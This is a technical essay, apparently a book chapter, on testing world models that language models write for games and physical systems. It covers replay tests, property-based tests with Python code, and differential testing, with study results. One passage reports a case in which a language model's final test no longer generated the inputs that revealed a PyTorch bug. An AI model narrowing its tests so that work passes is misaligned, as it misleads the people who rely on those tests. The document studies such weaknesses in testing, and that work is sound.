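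The planner in the study therefore holds each random action for several steps and always includes three constant plans: full left, full right and no thrust. These plans make the planner useful because they reach the distant rewards, but they also reach the places where the model is wrong. The random play-throughs in the acceptance test still draw each action independently, which is why so few reach position 8.

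Aguilar Martín also gave the same faulty models to a planner that uses the cross-entropy method. This planner draws 64 plans, keeps the best eight, draws new plans similar to those, and repeats this for five rounds. On the cart, it earned exactly the same reward with the model without the wall as with the true one. On the pendulum, the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. With the wall at 8, about one in 70,000 of this planner's simulated plans crossed the wall, compared with 7.7 per cent for the other planner.

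This planner avoided the false reward because it didn't search far enough to find it, and it could miss a real reward at the same distance. The study tried only one setting of the method, so the result is weak evidence about the method in general. But a successful trial with one planner doesn't show that the program will work with another. Upgrading the planner to search further can make a harmless omission in the same program serious.

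### Choosing a tolerance

A missing wall causes a large error in a few places, whereas people usually worry that continuous models have small errors everywhere. To compare the two, Aguilar Martín put different faults into the cart model and ran 300 tests on each, with 40 random play-throughs per test and a tolerance of 0.01. One faulty model omits the smooth slow zone, a stretch of track around position 4 with extra drag.

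| Fault in the model | Play-throughs that reveal it | Tests passed | Play cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall at 8 missing | 1.0% | 66.7% | 1.03 |
| Wall at 4 missing | 13.5% | 0.3% | 1.03 |
| Drag 3% too high | 0.01% | 99.7% | 0 |
| Drag twice as high | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Mild slow zone missing | 18.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Strong slow zone missing | 20.2% | 0% | −0.75 |

The test rejected three faults that did the planner no harm and passed the missing wall at 8 two times out of three. The strong slow zone even has a negative play cost, because a planner whose model included the zone often took the small reward, while one whose model left it out pushed through and earned more. These play costs apply to one planner and one arrangement of rewards, and doubled drag could matter a great deal in a task that needs precise braking.

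A stricter tolerance doesn't help find the missing wall at 8. The share of play-throughs that revealed it did not change as the tolerance varied from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3, because a cart that hits the wall at any real speed produces an error far above all these values, and a cart that never gets there produces none. The 3 per cent error in drag, however, showed up in every play-through at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and in almost none at 0.01. The tolerance therefore sets how much general inaccuracy a tester accepts, while finding a missing wall requires more or better-aimed play-throughs.

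Sensor noise makes the test looser, because the tester can only check whether noise of a known size could explain the difference between prediction and measurement. With the wall at 4 and 20 play-throughs per test, the wall-blind model passed 11 of 200 tests without noise. It still passed 11 with noise of up to ±0.3 in every measurement, but passed 32 at ±1 and 106 at ±3. The true model always passed. Noise hides many collisions only when it is of the same order as the cart's speed.

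Jumps also make it harder to compare whole trajectories. Suppose a program includes the wall but has the cart reach it a tenth of a second late. During that tenth of a second, the predicted speed might be 5 and the true speed 0, so a nearly perfect program fails by a wide margin. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) therefore allows a tolerance in time as well as in value. Over a fixed test duration and up to a fixed number of jumps, two trajectories count as close if their values match to within ε at moments no more than τ apart. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes a stricter alternative that also preserves the timing structure. A program that omits the wall would still fail under either tolerance if the trajectory reaches the wall, because the true cart stops and the predicted one keeps moving.

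### Where the test does prove something

For smooth models, passing a random test can guarantee accuracy between the recorded steps. Suppose that every point in some region lies within a distance ρ of a recorded step, and that the model matched all those steps to within ε. The true and predicted outcomes can each change by at most Lρ on the way to the nearest recorded step, so the model's error anywhere in the region is at most

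ε + 2Lρ.

*Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same reasoning to bound the error of neural networks with a known Lipschitz constant.

For the cart, Aguilar Martín divided the combinations of position, speed and thrust that can occur after one random step into 36 cells. With at least 95 per cent confidence, 40 random play-throughs put a recorded step in every cell, which gives ρ = 0.363. If the model is as smooth as the cart itself, its error in this region is then at most 0.93. The wall-blind model's error at the wall is about 4.2. For the test to miss an error that large in this region, L would have to exceed 5.77, which is 4.5 times the cart's own value.

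Forty random play-throughs rule out a broad class of large errors, but only near the start, at positions within about half a unit of 0 and speeds below 0.3. The same method covers a larger box, with position and speed both between −1 and 1, but with a looser error bound of 2.55. Only 1.9 per cent of the exploited planner's queries fell inside that larger box. The planner simulates about 200 plans of 40 steps at each of its 80 decisions, or about 640,000 queries per episode, and most of these are far from the start.

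The share was similar for the planner with the true rules, at 2.3 per cent, so the mismatch doesn't depend on the missing wall. Any planner that looks 40 steps ahead with sustained thrust soon leaves the region that random play covers. Even a guarantee for the whole track would not extend to the wall, because no finite L describes it.

### Programs written without the wall

Aguilar Martín wrote the wall-blind models discussed so far, then had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini write the programs from a text that gave the equations in full but left out the wall or stop. The prompt included 30 of the 3,200 steps from 40 random play-throughs, and the acceptance test used all 3,200. Because the text specified the exact order of the calculations, the test could use a tolerance of 10⁻⁹.

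With the wall at 8, 20 of 40 independent samples contained no contact with it, fewer than the 25 that the formula predicts. All 20 led to a program without a wall. Each program passed with a perfect score, and every planner that used one got stuck, with an average play cost of 0.999. The pendulum gave the same result for all 15 samples that missed the stop, with a play cost of 0.995. Four runs with Qwen3-Coder-30B and Claude Sonnet in which the sample missed the obstacle also gave this result.

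The agreement between language models is unsurprising because neither the text nor the recordings indicated an obstacle. When the text mentioned the wall, all 40 programs were correct on the first attempt. Samples that included contacts also usually led to a correct wall or stop, but never to a correct patch.

Across the experiments, 60 programs came from samples that had missed the obstacle. A held-out test of 40 new play-throughs rejected the 35 programs whose new sample included contact with the obstacle. It accepted the other 25, whose new samples also missed it.

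All three systems have short equations, and the language models received them in full, so a missing obstacle was almost the only possible error. More realistic physics leaves room for many others. In *Code to Control* (2026), planners using programs from GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder scored −87.4 and −69.4 on the simulated running robot Half-cheetah, while controllers that a language model wrote directly reached 3,959. No one has measured how often a program for such a system is accurate enough to pass a test but still lacks a contact or a joint limit.

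## Property-based testing with rules that must always hold

A test built from recordings can check only the situations that someone recorded. But a tester often knows facts that hold in every situation. In a game with one winner and one loser, the payoffs sum to zero whatever the moves were. A cart that starts to the left of a wall at position 8 is never at position 9. Checking such a fact takes no recording, so a computer can check it in thousands of new situations. Bai and Xiong's stress test exposed the missing elbow limit this way, since it only had to find an angle that the arm can't reach.

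Software testers call such a fact a property. Koen Claessen and John Hughes made property-based testing popular with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell that they published in 2000. Hypothesis is a widely used equivalent for Python. The tester writes the property and a generator, which is code that produces random valid inputs. The tool then runs the program on one input after another (100 by default in Hypothesis) and looks for a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. For a program *f* and a property P, the claim under test is

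for every valid input x, P(x, f(x)) holds,

and the test samples it because there are usually too many inputs to try them all.

When the tool finds a counterexample, it shrinks the input by deleting parts or replacing numbers with smaller ones. It keeps each change if the test still fails. The tester gets a small failing case instead of a long random one.

Most properties are partial, meaning some wrong programs also satisfy them. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program that loses some elements but passes a test that checks only whether the output is in order. In an example from *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), the test checks only the length of the output, so a program that sorts in the wrong direction passes.

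### Sequences and symmetries

Some faults appear only after several steps. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes a payment service that records two payments when a request times out and the customer tries again, although each request looks fine on its own. A stateful test therefore generates a sequence of actions and checks the properties after each action. Games need this kind of test because most positions arise only through play.

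A metamorphic relation links the results of two runs, so the tester doesn't have to know the correct result of either. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x). Rotating a tic-tac-toe board by 90 degrees must rotate the legal moves. Swapping the two players' roles throughout a position must swap their payoffs.

The relation has to be correct, though. A Connect Four position can be mirrored left to right but not rotated, because the pieces fall. In chess, even mirroring fails while castling is possible. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes where the relations come from as the method's lasting weakness, since people usually guess them or extract them from existing material. If a game has written rules, a tester can at least derive the relations from those.

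### A suite for a small board game

Take a toy game on a 5 × 5 board, with squares numbered 0 to 24, row by row. Player 0 starts with soldiers on squares 1, 2 and 3, and player 1 with soldiers on 21, 22 and 23. A soldier moves one square up, down, left or right, either to an empty square or onto an enemy soldier, which it captures. A player with no soldiers left loses, and the game is a draw after 60 moves. Suppose a language model has written this function for it:

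```python
def legal_actions(state):
    if is_over(state):
        return []
    board, me = state["board"], state["player"]
    return [(s, s + d) for s in range(25) if board[s] == me
            for d in (-5, -1, 1, 5)
            if 0 <= s + d < 25 and board[s + d] != me]
```

The following suite plays random games in the model and checks every position and every move:

```python
from copy import deepcopy
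from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def flip(s):                                  # mirror a square left to right
    return s + 4 - 2 * (s % 5)

def mirror(state):
    return {**state, "board": [state["board"][flip(s)] for s in range(25)]}

def check_state(state):
    actions = legal_actions(state)
    assert sum(payoffs(state)) == 0           # payoffs sum to zero
    assert bool(actions) != is_over(state)    # ended games stay ended
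    mirrored = {(flip(s), flip(t)) for s, t in actions}
    assert set(legal_actions(mirror(state))) == mirrored

def check_move(state, action):
    s, t = action
    me, you = state["player"], 1 - state["player"]
    before = deepcopy(state)
    after = apply_action(state, action)
    assert state == before                        # the input is unchanged
    assert apply_action(state, action) == after   # equal inputs, equal outputs
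    captured = int(before["board"][t] == you)     # only captures remove pieces
    assert after["board"].count(me) == before["board"].count(me)
    assert after["board"].count(you) == before["board"].count(you) - captured
    assert apply_action(mirror(state), (flip(s), flip(t))) == mirror(after)
    return after

@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 99), max_size=60))
def test_game(choices):
    state = INITIAL_STATE
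    check_state(state)
    for c in choices:
        if is_over(state):
            break
        actions = legal_actions(state)
        state = check_move(state, actions[c % len(actions)])
        check_state(state)
```

The test also fails if anything crashes. The generator produces a list of numbers, and the test uses each number to choose one of the legal actions. Any list therefore describes a game, including the shorter lists that shrinking produces.

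Suppose the test first fails on the list [87, 12, 59, 30, 76, 41], a game of six moves with a capture in the middle. Hypothesis can shrink it to [0, 0], a game in which player 0 moves a soldier from square 1 into the corner at 0, and player 1 advances from 21 to 16. The soldier in the corner now has two moves. In the mirrored position it stands in the opposite corner, on square 4, and has three moves, because the program also lets it move from 4 to 5. Those squares have consecutive numbers but lie on opposite sides of the board.

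Only the mirror check on legal actions catches this bug, because the false move captures nothing it shouldn't and the game still ends properly. The failure proves that one of the two lists of moves is wrong but not which one, and this is a limit of metamorphic relations. A replay test that compares legal actions would also find the bug once a recorded game brought a soldier to the edge, though the failing record might be 30 moves into the game.

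### Counterexamples as feedback

A small counterexample can also help a language model correct its program. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write heuristics for ten planning domains. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal. They wanted heuristics that would let a planner reach the goal without search, by always moving to a state with a lower estimate. The required property was that every state on such a path, except the goal, has a successor with a lower estimate, and that no such step leads to a dead end.

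The checker stopped at the first violation and returned the state, its estimate and its successors' estimates. The language model needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain, whereas the best earlier method writes 25 heuristics and keeps the one that solves the most training tasks. Without search, the new heuristics solved an average of 623.3 of 900 test tasks, compared with 430 for the earlier method. The earlier method solved 573 with search.

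Pereira and colleagues also ran the loop without counterexamples, telling the language model only which task the heuristic had failed to solve and how many states the search had examined. Those heuristics solved 572.7 tasks with search and 412.3 without search. The prompts without counterexamples also left out the property, so some of the gain may come from giving the language model a clearer goal.

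Pereira and colleagues tested heuristics, not world models. They took each domain's rules as given, and their checker used those rules to list each state's successors. Anyone testing a world model has no such rules to run, and can supply counterexamples only to properties that someone has written down.

### What the generator reaches

A property-based test can find a failure only in states that its generator produces. In the suite above, the length of the list limits the length of the game. Suppose a generator adds each further number with probability 5/6, for an average of five numbers per list. The chance of a list with at least 60 numbers is then (5/6)⁶⁰, or about one in 56,000, so a run of 100 tests would almost never reach the move limit. Always generating 60 numbers fixes this, but the games are still random play and have its usual weaknesses.

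A tester can instead generate positions directly, by placing soldiers at random and setting the move counter to any value. The last move of the game is then as easy to test as the first. But some of these positions, such as a board with no soldiers, can't occur in play. If the program fails on one of them, it's a false alarm, so the generator must produce only valid positions. A tester can also start from positions reached in a planner's own search.

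Naziri and colleagues describe a test of the database PostgreSQL that found a wrong result when two rows tied in the sort order. The test's generator drew sort keys from only five numbers and an empty value, so ties were common. If it had drawn keys from all integers, ties would have been rare and the test would probably have missed the wrong result.

The same test discards every query that the database rejects, so it can't detect a database that rejects valid queries. Similarly, the board-game suite takes its moves from the program's own list of legal actions, so it never tries a move missing from that list. The counter program that omits the option of taking three would pass such a suite.

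A test may also pass because someone narrowed its input generator after a failure. Naziri and colleagues describe a case in which a language model found and reported a bug in the machine-learning library PyTorch, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that revealed the bug. They recommend that test writers record the inputs they exclude.

For a tiny model, checking every state avoids the problem. The counter game, for example, has at most 20 combinations of pile and player. For larger models, a proof can cover all states at once. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write planning programs and proofs that the programs solve every valid task in a domain. The proof checker Lean accepted the proofs for 12 of 13 domains. The proofs concern plans and rely on a domain model, a definition of valid tasks and a set of invariants,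 all of which the researchers supplied. A similar proof could show that a world model's payoffs always sum to zero, but it would not verify rules that this property doesn't cover.

### Well-formed models of the wrong game

A program can satisfy every general property and still get the main rule backwards. In the counter game, whoever takes the last counter wins. If the program awards the win to the other player, payoffs still sum to zero, ended games stay ended, and swapping the players still swaps the payoffs. The program correctly models a different game, in which taking the last counter loses, so a planner that uses it will try to lose the real game.

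The largest measurement of this gap is the study by Djaffal and colleagues, in which 134 of 135 game models passed mechanical checks but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The checks test general properties, such as whether the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one and whether actions are valid in the states that offer them. The study also covers 275 models of everyday and culturally sensitive situations, for a total of 410.

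Djaffal and colleagues measured partial agreement by matching the states, actions and players of each game model with those of its reference, so that different names didn't count as errors, and comparing the first three moves. Coverage C is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision P is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference supports. The structural F1 score combines them as 2CP/(C + P) and equals 1 for a perfect match. The mean F1 was 0.366 and the median 0.178.

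In the games, coverage exceeded precision for all five language models, so they erred mainly by adding structure. Of the 107 game models that did not match exactly, 99 had a different number of end states, 55 had extra states and 52 had extra transitions. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest mean F1, at 0.171, although all 27 of its game models passed the mechanical checks. In the everyday situations, four of the five language models mostly left out things that the reference contained instead.

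A low score doesn't prove that a model is wrong, since one modeller may reasonably treat a deal of cards as one step and another as five. The study's data partly support this objection. When Djaffal and colleagues tried their metric on ten hand-written models of toy worlds, three scored between 0.68 and 0.78, which they attribute to finer branching. Agreement also varied more between games than between language models. They suggest that when all five language models diverge from the reference on the same game, the game's description probably allows several readings.

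But some differences can't be a matter of style. Adding a bid that the description rules out gives the planner a new option, whereas splitting one state into two that behave identically doesn't change any plan. Djaffal and colleagues plan to compare models by bisimulation, which treats two states as equal if no sequence of actions can tell them apart. That would remove the penalty for harmless splitting. Until someone makes that comparison, 28 of 134 is best treated as a lower limit on the share of faithful models.

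### Properties written by language models

Catching an invented bid requires a more specific property, such as a list of the bids the rules allow. Language models can also write such properties, and several recent studies measure how well they do.

In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) tested postconditions, which are properties of what a function returns and changes, for 420 functions from 121 open-source projects. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the original function satisfied it throughout the project's tests. A correct set also counted as complete if every deliberately faulty version of the function violated it, with about 24 such versions per function.

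| Language model | Correct | Correct and complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |

Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 faults that correct postconditions had missed. In 78 per cent of them, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely, for example by checking only its type or a rough range. In a world model, that would mean checking that a payoff is −1, 0 or 1 without checking who won. Many of the incorrect postconditions misused the specification language. After the researchers added a short guide to the language, Claude's share of correct postconditions rose to 81.4 per cent, but its share of complete ones rose only to 28.3 per cent. Both language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

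Even a proof that code satisfies a property doesn't reveal whether the property is too weak. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a case where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that allowed wrong results. The verifier accepted the function, and only ordinary tests with known answers exposed the weak postcondition.

Imperfect properties can still find many bugs. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) had language models write contracts, which also state what inputs a function may receive. An automatic checker using these contracts found 14 of the 19 bugs it could detect. Naziri and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write tests for ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and reported 180 bugs. By the time of the study, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3. Of the 180 bugs, 156 produced wrong results rather than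 crashes or hangs, so only tests that check the output could have found them.

These tests also raise false alarms. When Naziri and colleagues examined 30 failures by hand, only 9 were real faults. For a simpler tool that never runs its own tests, 4 of 30 were real. Both rates come from mature software with few bugs left to find, so a larger share of failures would probably be real in a newly written world model.

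Some false alarms arise because the language model misjudges what the program is for. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran an agent on 100 Python packages and judged 56 per cent of a sample of its bug reports to be valid. In one case, the agent assumed that a function for computing the date of Easter must return a Sunday. The maintainers replied that the non-Sunday dates were intended, because the function also supports a different calendar.

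Having someone other than the program's author write the tests also helps. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small web services. Tests from the language model that had written the program caught 85.1 per cent of the faults on average, while tests from the same model in a fresh conversation caught 95.4 per cent. The gain came from a minority of the faults, and one service showed no difference. The model in the fresh conversation also had more help, since it saw altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch.

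Only 0.7 to 2.3 per cent of the independent tests were wrong, but when an acceptance test requires every check to pass, a single wrong check can block a correct program. After Sion and April corrected a fault in their test runner, the combined tests still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases.

### The missing tiebreak

Property checks can pass a program that is missing a rule, as the army game shows. A program without the tiebreak declares a draw at the move limit even if one side has more pieces. It gives both players a payoff of 0, so the payoffs still sum to zero. Mirroring the board or swapping the players doesn't change the result. If the tester adapted the suite above to the army game's pieces, every check would pass, however many games the suite played.

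The model violates the property "at the move limit, the side with more pieces wins". A generator that places unequal armies just before the limit would expose the fault almost at once. A generator that plays random games from the start can miss it, because each game has only a 0.0253 probability of triggering the tiebreak. There is an 8 per cent chance that none of 100 games would trigger it.

But that property is the missing rule itself. It would reject a correct program for Lehrach and colleagues' original game, which has no tiebreak. Someone who knows that the rule applies could also add it to the rules text. Aguilar Martín had a language model write 20 programs from the complete text, and all 20 passed the acceptance test. The property is still useful if the language model misreads the rule or a later repair breaks it.

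Language models take most of their properties from the documents that describe the program (78 per cent in the study by Naziri and colleagues). If a rules text omits a tiebreak, a language model that writes both the program and the properties from that text will probably leave the tiebreak out of both.

A tester who reads the rules closely may at least notice that something is unclear. In Sion and April's experiment, testers that worked from the specification before seeing any code raised at least one open question in 91 per cent of runs. A tester of a game model might ask, "What happens at the move limit if one side has more pieces?", and someone who knows the game could answer. But such questions are not a reliable safeguard. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification, and the testers raised only some of them. None asked whether an administrator may read every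 user's documents, which is the example of an open question that Sion and April use to explain their method.

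## Differential testing against a second version

Differential testing means giving the same inputs to the world model and another program for the same game, then investigating every difference in their outputs. The other program can supply expected results that follow from rules the tester never thought of, whereas a tester can check a property only if someone already knows it.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL used the method on compilers, which turn source code into programs a machine can run. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. Working out by hand what a random 500-line program should print is slow, whereas comparing two outputs takes only computing time. Inputs made of random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage,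 so the engineers built a generator whose programs mostly compiled and ran.

After finding a difference, testers still have to investigate it. The engineers' tools cut each failing program from 500 or 600 lines to a few, often by compiling it 10,000 times or more. Some differences were not bugs, because the C standard leaves certain behaviour open and two correct compilers may handle it differently. The same bug also kept turning up until someone fixed it. Most of the bugs were in the compilers DIGITAL was using for comparison, not in its own.

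How much a difference between the two versions proves depends on what the second version is. It may be a program the tester trusts, the true environment, or just another program written by a language model.

### Comparing every state with a trusted program

With a trusted program and a small enough game, a tester can compare the two versions everywhere. This function does it for the counter game:

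```python
def compare(model, reference):
    queue, seen, differences = [reference.INITIAL_STATE], [], []
    while queue:
        state = queue.pop(0)
        if state in seen:
            continue
        seen.append(state)
        for name in ("is_over", "payoffs", "legal_actions"):
            if getattr(model, name)(state) != getattr(reference, name)(state):
                differences.append((name, state))
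        for action in reference.legal_actions(state):
            after = reference.apply_action(state, action)
            if model.apply_action(state, action) != after:
                differences.append(("apply_action", state, action))
            queue.append(after)
    return differences
```

The function visits all 18 reachable states. For the program that leaves out the option of taking three, it reports 12 differences, one for each state with at least three counters. For a program that awards the win to the wrong player, it reports two, one for each way the game can end. Both programs could pass a property-based test.

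Aguilar Martín ran such a comparison on a machine-written program for tic-tac-toe. The comparison covered all 5,478 reachable states and 16,167 transitions and found no difference that mattered to the planner. The lists of legal moves differed in 880 of the 958 positions where the game had already ended. The program doesn't check whether someone has won, so it still lists the empty squares as legal moves. In the other 78 ended positions, the board is full.

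These differences are harmless because this planner never requests the legal moves of a finished game. A planner that used an empty list of moves to detect the end of a game would keep playing after a win. A tester who dismisses a difference as harmless should therefore record the reason with the test, in case someone later changes the planner.

A machine-written model is often unnecessary when a trusted program exists. But the trusted program may be too slow for a search that needs thousands of predictions per move, and researchers also use known games to find out how reliable machine-written programs are in general.

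Comparing the two versions on every state soon becomes impractical, so the tester has to choose which states to compare. Trike has more than 3 million reachable states on a board with sides of six cells. A 6 × 6 tic-tac-toe board has up to 3³⁶ arrangements, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, because each square has three possible contents.

Even so, a trusted program that can start from any position is much more useful than recordings. In the army game, a few hundred random positions, with the move counter drawn evenly from 0 to 99, will probably include several with unequal armies one move from the limit. In those positions, the trusted program will return a win, while a program without the tiebreak will return a draw. The tester can therefore find the error without knowing that a tiebreak exists.

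### Counting moves in chess

Chess programmers have a compact form of this comparison called perft, short for "performance test". It counts the legal move sequences of a given length from a given position. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so the count from the starting position is 20 at depth 1 and 400 at depth 2. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Perft Results* lists the counts up to depth 15. For some depths it also lists how many sequences end in one of the game's special moves: en passant (an unusual pawn capture), castling (a joint move of king and rook) and promotion (a pawn becoming another piece).

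| Depth | Sequences | En passant | Castling | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,902 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 197,281 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4,865,609 | 258 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 119,060,324 | 5,248 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3,195,901,860 | 319,617 | 883,453 | 0 |
| 8 | 84,998,978,956 | 7,187,977 | 23,605,205 | 0 |
| 9 | 2,439,530,234,167 | 319,496,827 | 1,784,356,000 | 17,334,376 |

A program with no castling rule matches every count up to depth 6, even though the test has covered 119 million move sequences by then. Running time grows quickly with depth. At a billion sequences per second and without shortcuts, depth 9 takes about 41 minutes and depth 15 about 64,000 years.

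Chess programmers therefore also start from positions where the special moves can occur within a few moves. In one popular test position, 2 of the 48 possible first moves are castling, and en passant can follow one move later. Checking another position to a depth of three moves, or 62,379 sequences, exposed bugs in engines that were several years old. A well-chosen starting position can thus help more in finding bugs than a thousandfold increase in computing.

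When a count is wrong, a variant called divide helps find the cause. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it gives a separate count for each first move. The programmer plays a move whose count differs from a trusted engine's and repeats the comparison from the resulting position, one move shallower each time, until one faulty position is left.

For *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had coding agents write 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. They regard a passed perft as strong evidence that an engine generates moves correctly, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the rules. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, perft doesn't cover draws by repetition, by the fifty-move rule or by lack of material. It also doesn't check who wins, so leaving the tiebreak out of the army game wouldn't change any of the counts.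 And since perft compares totals, a missing move and a false one can cancel out.

### When only the true environment has the answer

Often there is no trusted program, and the tester can only compare against the true environment, such as a game server or a real cart on a track. The tester can start the environment and the program together, send both the same actions and compare them after each step. When they differ, the tester should set the program to the observed state, or the same mistake may reappear at every later step. If the environment is random, the tester has to give the program the same random outcomes and check their frequencies separately.

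This improves on replaying random recordings because the tester picks the actions and can, for example, drive the cart into the far end of the track. But most environments can't jump to an arbitrary state, so checking the last move of a 100-move game means playing the other 99 first. Each attempt may also cost money or, as in ARC-AGI-3, lower the score.

A second machine-written program can show where to use those attempts. Suppose one program for the cart contains the wall at position 8 and another doesn't. Comparing them over a million simulated steps takes little compute, and their predictions differ only where the cart would cross position 8. Random play seldom reaches that point, but one real run to it shows which program is right.

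### Why shared mistakes matter

This works only because one program includes the wall and the other leaves it out. If both leave it out, the comparison finds nothing. Comparing two versions therefore reveals fewer mistakes when both make them in the same places.

Suppose two versions are each wrong on a share *p* of all cases, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both versions always fail together. The probability that both are wrong on a given case is

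p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

For p = 5 per cent and 10,000 cases, this gives:

| | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Strongly correlated errors (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,405 |
| Exactly one wrong | 950 | 190 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 405 |
| Share of one version's errors that the comparison reveals | 95% | 19% |

The last row assumes that when both versions fail on the same case, they give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the comparison reveals those errors too.

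A tester who didn't know the error rates might also think the strongly correlated pair was better, because its versions disagree on only 1.9 per cent of cases instead of 9.5. If each case has one right answer, the disagreement rate does give a lower bound on the error rate. When two programs disagree on 9.5 per cent of cases, at least one of them is wrong on 4.75 per cent or more. But the disagreement rate gives no upper bound, because two programs can agree on every case and both be wrong.

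### How often separate versions fail together

Knight and Leveson's classic 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, examined whether running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote can make software reliable. They had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million more inputs.

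The versions were very reliable individually, but they failed together far more often than chance would predict. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with machine-written programs. They used the original specification with five coding agents, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions. The 48 versions that passed the 200 tests were then run on the million inputs, and failed on an average of 387 each. At that rate, a 200-case acceptance test would catch a faulty version only about 7 per cent of the time.

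Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language hardly reduced these joint failures. Shape of Code counts them separately for each language and finds 426 inputs for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. All of these are among the same 429, so there were at least 416 inputs on which two or more versions failed in each of the three languages.

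Majority voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, and voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The result for each group was almost all-or-nothing. The vote was never wrong in 11,844 groups, so the other 5,452 must have failed on an average of about 416 inputs each, nearly the whole shared set. These figures are consistent with about 18 versions sharing the same fault, so that the vote fails whenever a group contains at least two of them. If so, comparing two randomly chosen versions would expose the fault 48 per cent of the time and miss it 14 per cent of the time because both had it. In the remaining cases, neither version would have it.

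Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This is plausible, but every agent received the same specification, so the experiment can't show how much a different one would have helped. Shape of Code reports no known published study that tests this. The program in the experiment is also mostly geometry, and agents may share mistakes more or less often when they write code for game rules.

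Separate versions may even share code. A few of the chess engines in the study by Acher and Jézéquel called an existing chess library instead of implementing the rules. Checking such an engine against that library would compare the library with itself.

### Agreement on a missing rule

Shared errors are worst when the rules text is incomplete. Aguilar Martín had two OpenAI models write 120 programs for the army game from rules text that omitted the tiebreak, and none of the programs included it. Neither did three programs by Qwen3-Coder-30B and two by Claude Sonnet. Comparing any two of these 125 programs, even two written by different companies' models, would not reveal the missing rule.

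Differential testing is better at catching rules that a language model invents, because a second model would have to invent the same rule for the two versions to agree. For example, comparison with a version that lacked the bid levels Claude Opus 5 invented would have exposed them. But the results of Djaffal and colleagues suggest that an unclear description may mislead several models at once.

A second version is most useful if its rules come from a different source than the first version's, such as another edition of the rulebook or the notes of someone who plays the game. The evidence for this is indirect, but a different source could contain a rule that the first one lacks, and writing the second version in another programming language can't add that rule.

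### Finding inputs on which versions differ

Random inputs seldom hit the cases on which two mature programs differ, so several recent tools have a language model read the specification and aim the tests at those cases. *DIFFSPEC* (Rao, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2024), an early example, also gives the model the source code of the competing implementations and descriptions of past bugs. The number of tests on which implementations differ is a poor guide to the number of faults. For eBPF, a system for running small programs safely inside an operating system's kernel, *DIFFSPEC* produced 1,901 such tests, which led to at least four confirmed bugs. For WebAssembly, a portable format for programs, 299 such tests led to two bugs.

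In *CornerCase*, Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026) split test writing into two steps. A language model first reads the specification section by section and copies every sentence that restricts the input. It then writes tests just below, at and just above each limit. This method found up to 22 times as many differences as asking for tests in a single step. Singha and colleagues compared 38 implementations of five internet protocols and filed 42 reports. Developers have acknowledged 26 as bugs and fixed 18.

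Some of these bugs depend on the order of events, as many game rules do. For example, the mail server Mailpit accepted the start of a new message while the previous one was still open. Each command is valid on its own, but the protocol forbids that sequence.

Boundary tests would suit the army game well. Its rules text includes the 100-move limit even when it omits the tiebreak, so a test generator working from that text would try games that end exactly at the limit. Comparison with a trusted program would expose the fault in the first such game with unequal armies. A second program written from the same text would also score that game as a draw, so comparison with it would miss the fault.

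These tools shift the work from writing tests to judging the results. Singha and colleagues found hundreds of differences per protocol, including real bugs, configuration mistakes and cases where the specification arguably allows both behaviours. When several versions are compared, the majority result can suggest where to look first. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (Zheng, Qu and Lyu, 2026) compared three simulators for hardware designs and found 15 previously unreported bugs and inconsistencies. In one case, two simulators rejected an expression that the third accepted, and rejecting it was correct under the language standard.

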